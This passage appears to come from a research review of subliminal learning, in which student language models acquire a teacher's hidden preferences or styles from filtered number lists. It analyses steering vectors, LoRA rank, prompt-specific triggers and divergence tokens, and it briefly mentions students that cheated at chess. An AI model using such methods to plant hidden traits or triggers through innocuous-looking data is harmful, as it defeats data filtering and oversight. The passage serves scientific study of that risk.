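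The influence was spread across many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their predicted effect on "elephant", divided the ranking into tenths and excluded one tenth at a time. The rate of "elephant" rose steadily from 1% when they excluded the most favourable tenth to 50% when they excluded the least favourable, and it passed the level for random exclusion near the middle. This fits many weak ties better than one strong one. The method also worked best on models whose vocabularies contain whole multi-digit numbers, as the entanglement account predicts.

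Other details fit less well with a fixed coupling in the output matrix. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders. Long and Paulo raised the elephant's rate to 80% using estimates of influence made after a first round of training on random numbers, but to no more than 28% using estimates from the untrained model. A number's influence on an animal apparently depends on the state of the whole network and changes during training. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works.

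"Transmitted" often means only that the student's behaviour depends on the teacher's, so if the teacher had loved tigers, the student would have named the tiger. Comparing students of different teachers can establish this. But the word also suggests that the student receives a copy of some inner state of the teacher. Long and Paulo's models had no such state to copy, yet they named the elephant more often than GPT-4.1 students named the owl.

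Long and Paulo's choice of which numbers to leave out still brought information about elephants into the experiment. In ordinary subliminal learning, the teacher's altered probabilities determine the numbers. Long and Paulo instead selected numbers by their predicted effect on answers to favourite-animal questions, which were also the test. Their procedure was bound to favour whatever change raised the score, including a narrow one. Lists from a teacher prompted to love owls reflect everything the prompt changed in the teacher, and aren't selected to raise a score. We therefore can't infer from Long and Paulo's models that a teacher's lists produce only a narrow bias.

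Even without a teacher, the elephant students could have something deeper than an output bias. The absence of a teacher only bears on where their preference came from, and selected random numbers could produce a disposition as easily as an output bias.

### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

The entanglement account is incomplete because the output matrix doesn't explain why a shift in the student's activations while it writes numbers would also occur when it answers the test questions about animals. A sufficiently flexible student could shift its activations after a request for numbers but not after a question about animals, in which case the number lists would have no effect on the test.

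Experiments on the training method suggest why many students don't distinguish between the two situations. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students with LoRA adapters of ten different ranks. Transfer increased with rank up to a point and then decreased, and the rank that produced the most transfer depended on the animal. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the teacher's favourite animal, averaged over datasets generated with different random seeds.

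| Animal | Before training | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

Transfer peaked at rank 8 for the cat. Nief and colleagues report a peak at rank 64 for the eagle, the owl and the wolf, but their detailed results put the eagle's peak at 128 and the wolf's at 32. The dolphin showed no effect at any rank. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning.

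Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the number lists in two ways. It can learn the teacher's distribution of digits specifically for number requests, or it can make a broader change that produces roughly the right digits and also favours the animal. A small adapter may have room only for the broader change, while a large one can fit the direct solution. Consistent with this, the single strongest direction in adapters of rank below 64 was enough to recover most of the effect. Transfer also usually faded when the test used a different system prompt from the training, as expected if the shift depends on particular wording.

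The cat's rate falls below its starting level at high ranks, which appears to support the output-bias view. If the lists taught the student to love cats, a student with more capacity should learn this at least as well. The preference looks like a side effect of a crude fit to the numbers, and it goes away once the student can fit them properly.

The curve is less reliable than it looks, however, because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and obtained 87% for the cat with a rank-1 adapter, so a low rank doesn't by itself prevent transfer. There are also exceptions to the finding that transfer disappears under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer of ordinary preferences under full fine-tuning in three model families, but they did find some when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a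 prompt. Feng and colleagues obtained strong transfer by using many more lists. Full fine-tuning evidently doesn't always stop a student from acquiring the preference, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation.

Studies also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights. Nief and colleagues report similar transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest such rule, and with AdamW, the usual choice, which scales each weight's adjustment separately. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer the preference even when it fitted the numbers equally well. Claims about which training methods permit subliminal learning remain provisional until someone explains the discrepancy.

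A preference can be an accident of the training method and still affect much of the student's behaviour. Nief and colleagues kept the output matrix frozen, so their students' preference for cats must come from changes earlier in the network. They traced most of the effect to the first half of the layers. A change that early passes through all the later layers before it reaches the output, so it could influence much more than which animal the student names. Sensitivity to LoRA rank therefore shows that the preference is hard to produce reliably, but it is only weak evidence about how shallow the preference is once it exists.

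### Divergence tokens

The main reply to the entanglement account came from Schrodi and colleagues in 2025. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi's team showed that subliminal learning persists when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled with the animal. If links like the one between 087 and "owl" carried the preference, removing the entangled numbers should have prevented the transfer.

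Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. For example, suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher have both written "654, 8" and always choose their most likely next digit. If both would continue with 2, the student learns the same thing from that position whichever teacher it has. If, a few numbers later, the owl teacher would write 7 where the cat teacher would write 4, that position contains information about which animal the teacher prefers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded these rare positions from the training objective.

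As expected, the signal lies where the teachers differ, since the student has no other way to tell an owl teacher from a cat teacher. But it is surprising that so few positions are enough, and that the tokens there need no special connection to the animal. The preference also transferred when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, so the student doesn't need to see the teacher's less likely choices, though seeing them may help for some animals. Nief and colleagues found that the cat preference transferred best from a teacher that always chose the most likely digit, and the eagle preference from one that sampled more randomly. They suggest that the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergent positions, but they have not tested this.

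Madl argues that the two accounts describe different experiments. Excluding the neighbouring tokens nearly eliminates the transfer in Madl's setting, but excluding the entangled tokens leaves it intact in Schrodi and colleagues' number-list setting. Divergence tokens may account for most of ordinary subliminal learning and entanglement for a little, though no one has measured their shares. The owl and cat results come from number lists, so Schrodi and colleagues' finding is more relevant to them, and the simple version of the entanglement account probably doesn't explain them.

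The output-bias view does not depend on token entanglement. We can use divergence tokens to identify which parts of the lists the student learns from, but not what it learns. A student could learn entirely from a few unentangled digits and still acquire only a higher logit for "owl". Evidence against the output-bias view has to come from the student's answers.

Blank and colleagues report that a cat student never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. A uniform increase in the logit of "cat" should make that answer more common too. In their experiments, the rate of naming the cat as the favourite animal rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, which multiplies the odds by about 100, equivalent to adding 4.6 to the logit. If the base model named the cat as its least favourite once in a thousand answers, a student with the same addition should do so in about 9% of them. Blank and colleagues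 mention the observation only in passing and don't give the base model's rate. If that rate were one in a million, the uniform bias would raise it only to one in ten thousand, and a short test would probably miss the difference.

This would be a good test of the output-bias view if the starting rate were known and less extreme, because both questions contain the words "favourite animal" and the same one-word answer would fit either. If the bias operated after only one of the questions, the student would be distinguishing between liking and disliking, which a higher logit for "cat" does not explain.

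## The case that the trait is a stable disposition

Blank and colleagues locate the change in the activations that one layer passes to the next, before the output matrix. On their account, a system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in much the same direction whatever the user asks, and training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar shift. The student's shift occurs on every prompt, so it affects answers to questions about animals as well as requests for numbers. The student could have more than an output bias, because later layers can turn one shift into many kinds of answer.

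### Comparing teacher and student

Blank and colleagues measure the teacher's shift on number requests. The teacher vector is the steering vector that the trait prompt produces in the base model:

*v*ₜ = mean over *x* of [*h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)].

Here *x* is a number request and *h* stands for the base model's activations at the marker that opens its reply. The student vector is the average difference that training has made, with the neutral prompt in both cases:

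*v*ₛ = mean over *x* of [*h*ₛ(neutral prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)],

where *h*ₛ stands for the student's activations. The cosine then measures how closely the two directions agree:

cos(*v*ₜ, *v*ₛ) = (*v*ₜ · *v*ₛ) / (‖*v*ₜ‖ ‖*v*ₛ‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Over the first 1,000 steps of training, it rose steadily for every trait tested, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a student whose teacher had a neutral prompt.

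High cosines would mean little if all trait prompts shifted the activations in the same way, because a cat-loving teacher's student would match an otter-loving teacher just as well. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over all traits from each vector before comparing them. Students still matched their own teachers closely, while the cosine between a student and another trait's teacher was typically near zero.

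### Adding and removing the vectors

A match in direction might be a by-product of training that has no influence on the answers. To find out, Blank and colleagues intervened on the activations of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. When they added the student vector to the untrained base model, it expressed the trait significantly more often. They then tried to undo the change in a trained student. Deleting everything along the vector could have damaged the model, so they restored the component that the base model would have had on the same text. If *u* is the student vector scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

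*h*′ = *h*ₛ + [(*h* − *h*ₛ) · *u*] *u*.

Everything at right angles to *u* stays as training left it. This edit removed over half of the trait-related behaviour.

They made the corresponding changes to the teacher while it wrote the lists. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the teacher vector, the lists transmitted almost nothing. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector to the base model, the lists transmitted the preference. Similar experiments with computer code, paraphrased text and three LoRA ranks gave the same overall result.

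A teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers also passed it on. Its students named the cat 19.2% of the time after nine passes over the lists. Adding the student vector to the base model reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80%.

These experiments show that the direction can cause the trait and that the student partly depends on it. They are weaker evidence of what a trained student does in ordinary use, because the interventions needed different settings to work. In Qwen, Blank and colleagues added the student vector from layer 10 at every layer, at 0.6 times its measured size, but added the teacher vector from layer 23 at that layer, at three times its size.

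Another of their tests suggests how much of the cat prompt's effect the vector misses. Without the prompt, the base model predicted the cat teacher's lists with an average loss of 0.727 per token (the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token). Adding the teacher vector at half strength lowered the loss by 0.045, about a third of the 0.141 reduction from adding the prompt itself. Some of the remaining difference may be unrelated to cats, but some may be an influence of the prompt that a constant vector cannot express. In the abstract they published in June 2026, Blank and colleagues wrote that a single steering vector mediates subliminal learning, and in the current version they write "primarily mediated".

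A team at MIT found a similar constant shift in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that students trained only on numbers represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. The team averaged each student's change in activations over text tokens and added the result to the base model. This moved the base model's representations of the pictures in the same direction, by 211% of the student's own shift. The added vector overshoots, so it doesn't exactly imitate training, but the test confirms the direction in a second laboratory and a different model.

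### Which traits transfer

If students acquire a trait by learning the teacher's vector, the trait should transfer only when that vector can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how often the base model named each animal when steered with that animal's teacher vector, and how often students named it after training on the teacher's lists. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752 across the animals. For the raccoon, the rabbit, the giraffe and the frog, steering never produced the animal's name, and training did not transfer the preference. For the peacock, steering worked but two passes over the lists had no effect. After ten passes, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

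The steering test needs no student, so it can be used to predict transfer before a student is trained. But an output bias could produce a similar correlation. If every teacher's lists added the same amount to the logit of its animal, steering and training would both seem to fail for any animal that the base model almost never names. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) reach the related conclusion that transfer from steered teachers depends on whether training shifts the activations enough to overcome the student's prior preferences. Comparing animals that the base model names equally often would show how much the steering test adds to what those starting rates already predict.

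Starting rates are a less plausible explanation for traits of style. Blank and colleagues prompted one teacher to be a pirate and another to love haiku, then trained students on their numbers. When asked to describe itself in a few words, the base model gave its name and maker, while the pirate student's reply began "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack". When asked about a river, the base model wrote a paragraph and the haiku student wrote three short lines of verse, although they did not have a haiku's syllable count. These are selected examples, so they don't show how consistently the students kept up the style. But adding a constant to a few logits would not produce coherent sentences in pirate dialect, or line breaks in sensible places. Nief and colleagues give a smaller example, the answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" to the favourite-animal question.

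Blank and colleagues then steered teachers with vectors instead of trait prompts. They used vectors for happiness, piracy, Shakespearean language, nature and concision, and collected 100,000 number lists for each. Two more vectors, for Gen-Z slang and baby talk, produced the intended style less than 20% of the time even in the teacher. They also tried random directions and random features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many components. Students learned the direction in every case. The cosine between the student's change and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 steps, and the students predicted text from the steered teacher better than the base model did. Yet the students' style changed only when the vector could change the base model's style.

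A student can therefore acquire its teacher's vector and still give entirely normal answers, so having the vector is not evidence of a disposition. A random vector may have no visible effect, while the pirate vector changes how the model talks about itself, its day and its hobbies. Whether the student has a disposition depends on how much of its behaviour the vector affects.

### Why the base model matters

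The vector account also offers an explanation for why the trait transfers only when teacher and student share a base model. Steering a teacher towards cats makes it more likely to mention cats, as it would in any model that has a concept of cats. It also slightly alters which digits the teacher chooses, through connections peculiar to that model. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the digits. Shifting along its own cat direction helps a student with the same weights predict those digits, because that direction has the same accidental effects on numbers. In a different model, the cat direction affects digits differently, so training on the lists doesn't push that model along its cat direction.

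Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They checked whether steering each model with its own vector made it better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. The vectors reliably helped when the teacher was the same model, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Likewise, when each model was trained on the other's data, none of three preferences (cat, dog and tiger) transferred in either direction. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, each one's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though less than they helped it predict its own.

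In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the role of accidental connections by creating more of them. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. If the preference passed through meaningful associations, such as nine with a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened transfer. Transfer instead increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This fits the vector account, because noise shared by teacher and student gives any direction more accidental effects on numbers. Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the experiment and acknowledge that it doesn't prove that such connections are the main cause in the original models. Giving the teacher and student different noise would be a useful check, since transfer should then fall if the vector account is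 right.

### Asking about disliked animals

Blank and colleagues remark that cat students never name the cat as their least favourite animal, but they give no figures, and their steering experiments show that such a pattern depends on the strength of the steering vector. When they steered too strongly, the model named the animal whatever they asked, including which animal it liked least. They therefore limited their tests in Llama and OLMo to strengths at which the animal appeared in fewer than 10% of answers to such negative questions. A uniform increase in one logit would behave in much the same way, bringing out the word only where it was already a plausible answer unless the increase was very large.

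The MIT team supplies figures from questions about the animals that a student loves and hates. It trained three students on lists from a teacher that loved cats and three on lists from a teacher that hated them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* gives the percentage of answers that named a cat:

| Model | "What animal do you love?" | "What animal do you hate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 0 |
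| Students of the teacher that loves cats | 42 | 0 |
| Students of the teacher that hates cats | 39 | 20 |

The students of the cat-loving teacher behaved as Blank and colleagues describe, but a word bias could also explain their behavior. The rise from 8% to 42% multiplies the odds by about 8. A rate of up to about 0.4% could still produce no cats in 750 answers (250 per student). A uniform bias could therefore go unnoticed if the base model's rate were below about 0.05%, and a reported rate of 0% is compatible with that.

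The students of the cat-hating teacher are more informative, because only the attitude toward the animal changes. They named the cat as an animal they love almost as often as the other students did. Two of the three hardly ever named it as an animal they hate, and the third did so in 60% of its answers. Most of these students had evidently learned to mention cats often without acquiring the teacher's attitude toward them. The base model's tendency to describe cats as lovable probably determined which question led them to answer "cat".

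The teacher's attitude mattered for other traits. Students of teachers that loved owls or the colour crimson named them as favourites in 9% and 65% of answers respectively, compared with 0% and 3% when the teachers hated them. But even students of teachers that hated them gave the trait a higher log-probability than the base model did, so the hatred may have weakened the transfer without making the students dislike owls or crimson.

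The students' weights show the teacher's attitude more clearly than their answers do. The MIT team devised a "weight lens", which measures how much of a student's LoRA update points along the base model's representation of each candidate word. With one version of the measure, "disgusting" ranked first among 12,688 English words for all 19 students of hating teachers and for none of the 30 students of loving teachers. When the candidates were phrases, "hate" plus the trait's name ranked above "love" plus the name for 18 of the 19. Those 18 included the cat students, even the two that said they loved cats and almost never said they hated them.

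Training had therefore passed on something about disgust that the questions did not reveal. It may be a general negativity, which could be tested by sampling the students' opinions of unrelated things. For cats, the evidence best supports a tendency for the animal to come to mind, rather than a liking for it. That tendency counts as a disposition if it affects many kinds of behaviour.

### Whether one vector can stand in for a prompt

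The vector account is best supported for teachers that were steered with a vector. Hadley and Gultepe doubt that it extends to teachers with a system prompt. They trained students on 30,000 lists from each kind of teacher and averaged the change that the LoRA adapter made to the student's activations. In students of steered teachers, this change closely resembled the teacher's steering vector and peaked at the layer where that vector had been applied. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they had acquired the preference for the target animal at least as well. In Llama, their preference was close to 100%.

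This comparison only slightly weakens the case, because the two groups used different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe took the vector for the request "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average for 55 animals, so theirs represents cats as a topic. Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the effect of a cat-loving prompt on number requests. A student could therefore match Blank and colleagues' vector without matching Hadley and Gultepe's.

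Hadley and Gultepe avoided this difficulty in a further experiment, where they froze the model and trained only a single added vector, which could take any direction, on the number lists. The trained vector transferred the preference better than a LoRA adapter did when the lists came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. However, the vector acted at only one layer, which is how they had steered the teachers. They point out that a system prompt changes the activations at every layer, and Blank and colleagues had to add the student vector at every layer to reproduce the trait. Training a vector that acts at all layers on the prompted teachers' lists would be a fairer test. For now, the claim that students of prompted teachers learn essentially one vector is well supported in Qwen2.5-7B but open to doubt elsewhere.

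A disposition need not take the form of a single vector. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, treat the student as learning to behave as though it had read the teacher's prompt. Suppose we take the base model, give it some system prompt *s*, and measure its average loss on lists written under the true prompt *s*\*. That loss is

*L*(*s*) = constant + mean over *x* of KL(*p*(· | *x*, *s*\*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *s*)).

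The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. No prompt can therefore predict the teacher's number lists better than the prompt that produced them, and under mild conditions every other prompt does worse. In principle, one could use enough lists to identify the teacher's entire prompt, including whether it expressed love or hatred.

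Hu and colleagues built a method that approximates this search. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, tunes them until the base model predicts the lists well, and then has the model write out its system prompt. It keeps the sentences that best predict the lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt recovered from a cat teacher's lists included the phrase "a profound love for cats". Models given the recovered prompts named the animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original prompts. The data therefore contain much more than a slight preference for one word, though the enthusiastic wording might partly reflect how Qwen writes system prompts. Applying the method to lists from a teacher prompted to hate cats would settle whether it does.

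The method also recovered traits from lists that had no visible effect on ordinary students. Hu and colleagues then changed the training by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the matrix that converts tokens into activations. Some models that had shown no subliminal learning acquired the trait, so the lists had contained information that those models did not learn under the usual training. This complicates the explanation that some traits fail to transfer because they lack an effective steering vector. Both explanations can hold, because a prompt may leave a clear trace in the numbers that is still difficult for a LoRA adapter to learn.

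### How training finds the direction

Each number list pulls the student only weakly towards the teacher's vector. Blank and colleagues compared lists from a cat-loving teacher with lists from a neutral one. For each, they computed the gradient, which shows how to change the activations to improve predictions. The difference between the gradients had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. They argue that the optimizer determines whether this component accumulates. In a LoRA adapter, a small fraction of the parameters receives very large gradients, which dominate the update under plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, scales the update for each parameter separately, so the weaker signal can build up.

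They tested the explanation by freezing the tenth of the parameters whose updates Adam scaled down most and using the same scale for all the others. Transfer still occurred, which suggests that Adam helps mainly by keeping a few parameters from changing too much. They could not reproduce the successful runs that Nief and colleagues got with plain gradient descent by tuning the training settings.

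*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) examines how training finds the direction in a much simpler student. The researchers steered teachers with a known vector, then used plain gradient descent to train students made of the frozen base model plus one adjustable vector. This let them compare the student's vector directly with the teacher's. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. Those that learned only from the digits the teacher sampled remained well short of it, even with tens of thousands of lists.

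The explanation begins with the fact that some parts of the vector hardly affect numbers. The lists initially push the student towards *Fv*ₜ instead of *v*ₜ, where the matrix *F*, known as the Fisher information, measures how strongly a shift in each direction changes the predicted digits. Further training gradually corrects the distortion. In a direction where *F* has strength λ, the fraction of the teacher's vector that the student has recovered after *k* steps of size η is

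1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ.

A hundred steps recover nearly all of the component along a direction if ηλ is 0.1, but only about 10% if ηλ is 0.001. Directions about which the numbers carry little information therefore require long training, which also amplifies the random error in the sampled digits, most of all in those directions. Chen and colleagues found that with 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew. With 8,000 lists, it was lowest after 880 updates.

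This gives a reason why new lists help more than repeated passes over old ones. It might also explain why Blank and colleagues saw weaker results in Qwen when they extended training from two passes to ten, although Chen and colleagues caution that they studied neither prompted teachers nor LoRA students. The near-exact recovery matters most for the question of what the student acquires. Lists from a steered teacher contain the steering vector itself, including components that have little to do with choosing numbers, so a student that recovers the vector also acquires its effects in other contexts.

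### What a learned direction amounts to

The vector may still have only a narrow effect in other contexts. Morgulis and Hewitt trained steering vectors to make a chosen word or phrase as probable as possible, including false statements such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". At high strength, these vectors made the model repeat the phrase whatever the prompt. Students trained on the steered teachers' numbers gave the phrases a higher probability than before, though still a low one. Their activations shifted along the teacher's vector, and when the teacher's steering started at a later layer, the shift was largest at later layers. The students copied these vectors as faithfully as in the pirate experiments, even though each vector did little more than make one phrase more likely. Vectors computed from a trait prompt are likely to have broader effects, because the teacher is prompted to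 let the trait influence all its answers.

A finished student may apply its shift consistently from one prompt to the next, but the size of the shift depends on chance and on when training stops. Across six students of the same kind, Blank and colleagues report an average cat rate of 67.7% with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between students. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that traits often rise and then fall again during training.

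Blank and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the account. In Qwen, the student vector neither reproduces nor removes the whole effect. Transfer is much weaker in Gemma-3-4B, and they found none for prompted preferences under full fine-tuning. The account also doesn't cover the small network that learned to classify handwritten digits from its teacher's spare outputs. When they let that student change only the constants it adds at each layer, the closest equivalent of learning a steering vector, its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, so subliminal learning can evidently occur without steering vectors.

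Some students do learn a shift that affects many answers, which is broader than a bias toward certain words but not necessarily a goal. The pirate student described itself as a treasure hunter, but the pirate style requires that, so it isn't evidence that the student would choose one plan over another to get treasure. An added vector is roughly constant, while pursuing an outcome requires acting differently as circumstances change. The rest of the network could provide that flexibility if it can already plan and the vector changes what it plans for. The students that cheated at chess had learned from a steered teacher, so a transmitted direction can change moves in a game as well as words. Blank and colleagues judged their students by their written answers to questions, and none of those questions gave a student anything to obtain.

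## Whether the trait holds when the prompt, task or topic changes

Blank and colleagues measured the student's shift under a neutral system prompt, so their results don't show whether it persists under a different one. Preferences transmitted through number lists mostly don't persist when the system prompt changes. Harmful behaviour carries over better to new topics and new kinds of request, but the experiments that measured this kept the system prompt the same.

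### Changing the system prompt

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a default system prompt that introduces it as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. This prompt usually precedes every number request during training and every question about animals afterwards. Nief and colleagues varied the prompt separately in training and testing. They trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's number lists under the default prompt, a version that named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or an empty prompt, then tested each student under all three. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the wolf, for students with rank-32 adapters.

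| Prompt in training | Tested under Qwen prompt | Tested under empty prompt | Tested under ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The Qwen-trained student's preference for the wolf seems to almost disappear when the prompt changes. Scores can be compared fairly only within a column, because the prompt affects how often the model names the wolf even when nothing has transferred. Under the empty prompt, the Qwen-trained student named the wolf in 12.9% of answers and the ChatGPT-trained student in 13.0%. This similarity suggests that the Qwen-trained student's increase over the untrained model's 8.9% is not a remnant of its preference. Under the ChatGPT prompt, the Qwen-trained student scored 19.9%, close to the 18.8% of the student trained with no prompt.

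All of these students had a wolf-loving teacher, so these tests would miss a small preference shared by all the mismatched cases. Testing students of a neutral teacher under each prompt would reveal it. Any such preference is unlikely to be large, because the two mismatched groups' rates under the empty prompt stayed between 10.7% and 13.3% at every LoRA rank from 2 to 256. Over the same ranks, the Qwen-trained student's rate under its own prompt varied from 1.0% to 50.4%.

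The adapter still affects a student's answers under a prompt not used in training. Students trained on numbers under the ChatGPT or empty prompt named the wolf, the teacher's preferred animal, less often under the Qwen prompt than the untrained model did.

These results show that any output bias in the student must depend on the system prompt. A uniform bias would add a constant to the logit of "wolf", multiplying its odds by the same factor under every prompt. The rise from 8.9% to 50.4% multiplies the odds by about 10, which would take 13.0% to about 61% under the empty prompt and 18.8% to about 71% under the ChatGPT prompt. These predictions are rough because the rates are averaged over fifty wordings, but a uniform bias should still have raised both rates noticeably.

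Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee transfer either. With the ChatGPT prompt in both stages, the wolf's rate reached 97.9% at rank 8, the highest rate Nief and colleagues report, but the owl, the eagle and the cat showed little or no effect. The next table gives the highest rate at any rank when the prompt was the same in both stages. The nonsense prompt is a short text about ceiling fans, umbrellas and carburettors.

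| Animal | Qwen | ChatGPT | Claude | Empty | "You are helpful." | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 50.4 | 97.9 | 75.8 | 19.9 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Owl | 21.4 | 1.5 | 41.9 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 22.0 |
| Eagle | 71.9 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| Cat | 39.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Nief and colleagues conclude that prompts naming an AI system generally transmit more of a trait. The results for the wolf fit this pattern, but those for the eagle don't, since the nonsense prompt transmitted it far better than the ChatGPT or Claude prompts did. No simple rule predicts which prompt will work for which animal.

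They also trained students with the Qwen text as the system prompt, then moved it to the start of the user's message for the test. The highest rate of naming owls rose from 21.4% to 57.9%, while the highest rate for eagles fell from 71.9% to 26.3%. The increase for owls is hard to interpret because the untrained model might also name them more often when the text is in the user's message. Even a rank-1 student reached 33.7% with the text there, up from 0.6% with it in the system prompt.

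### Where the adapter acts

To find where the preference enters the computation, Nief and colleagues applied a LoRA adapter to only some tokens of the prompt. The student showed most of its preference for cats or eagles when the adapter was on only at the token "Qwen" in the system prompt, and almost none when the adapter was on everywhere except that token.

A single early token can have this influence because the attention part of each layer lets later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. The rest of the layer, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Nief and colleagues still recovered the effect when they restricted the adapter further, to the feed-forward networks in the first half of the layers at the token "Qwen". They caution that the reverse test, which leaves those parts out, is less conclusive. Parts of the adapter can interfere with each other, so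 some combination of the remaining parts might produce the preference on its own.

The LoRA formula suggests how an adapter can respond to one token in particular. If *x* is the vector of activations that enters a weight matrix, the adapter adds (α/*r*)*BAx* to the output. At rank 1, *A* is a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, so the addition is

α (*a* · *x*) *b*.

The adapter always adds the same direction, *b*, but how much it adds depends on how well *x* matches *a*. If *a* · *x* is 2 at "Qwen" and 0.05 at "ChatGPT", the adapter pushes the student forty times as far along *b* for Qwen as for ChatGPT. Larger adapters can combine many pairs of *a* and *b*, but a single pair accounts for most of the effect at ranks below 64.

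Training could plausibly tie the shift to the default system prompt. That prompt precedes every number list, so a change in how the student processes "Qwen" can influence every digit it predicts. The training data contain no other system prompt, so training does not penalise the student for tying the shift to this one.

Nief and colleagues then tested whether the shift itself depends on the Qwen prompt. They ran a student that had acquired the preference under the Qwen prompt and recorded the outputs of its feed-forward networks in the first half of the layers. They copied these outputs into the untrained model while it processed a question under the ChatGPT prompt (activation patching). The untrained model then expressed the preference, although it had no adapter and its prompt didn't mention Qwen. The copied activations worked at many positions in the prompt but not at the last token before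 the answer, apparently because the later layers have to pick up the signal through attention.

A mismatched prompt therefore seems to remove the preference because the adapter no longer produces the shift, not because the shift has no effect under the new prompt. The copied outputs also contain whatever Qwen normally computes about its own name. Copying activations from the untrained model under the Qwen prompt would be a useful control to show whether that information contributes.

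Transfer under an empty prompt is consistent with this account. The prompt contains no name for the adapter to respond to, but the text still contains the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply. Nief and colleagues found that switching the adapter on only at these markers recovered the preference, and switching it off there removed it. Training and testing without the markers also eliminated transfer.

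The same markers appear under the ChatGPT prompt, but the preference learned under an empty prompt didn't carry over to it, probably because a token's activations depend on all the text before it. A marker that follows a description of ChatGPT has different activations than it would after an empty prompt, and may match *a* less well.

### A general direction behind a narrow trigger

The two preceding accounts are compatible if the student has learned a general direction and a narrow trigger for it. The direction would be the kind of shift that Blank and colleagues found, and the trigger would explain why the preference is so fragile. Blank and colleagues computed the student's vector with the same neutral prompt, so the trigger was present in their measurements. They no longer needed a trigger when they added the vector directly to the base model.

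This is the best available explanation of the wolf results, but the patching experiment supports only part of it. The experiment showed that the copied activations work under another system prompt and at several positions, but it tested only the model's choice of favourite animal. A direction that only makes the word "wolf" more likely would produce the same result, and some of Morgulis and Hewitt's steering vectors did little more than promote one phrase. The evidence for wider effects comes from other students, such as the one that talked like a pirate. Repeating the patching experiment on that student would test both parts of the explanation together. Under the ChatGPT prompt, the student should describe itself normally, and the copied activations should make it talk like a pirate again.

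Nief and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism. When a model reads a name, its early feed-forward networks add facts about whatever the name refers to. The adapter may use this process, so that the student retrieves a preference for wolves along with facts about Qwen. This would explain why names often make good triggers. The preference would then be more like a belief about a character called Qwen than a change in what the model favours under any name. However, the eagle's 46.2% under a prompt about ceiling fans and the empty-prompt results are evidence against a name being necessary.

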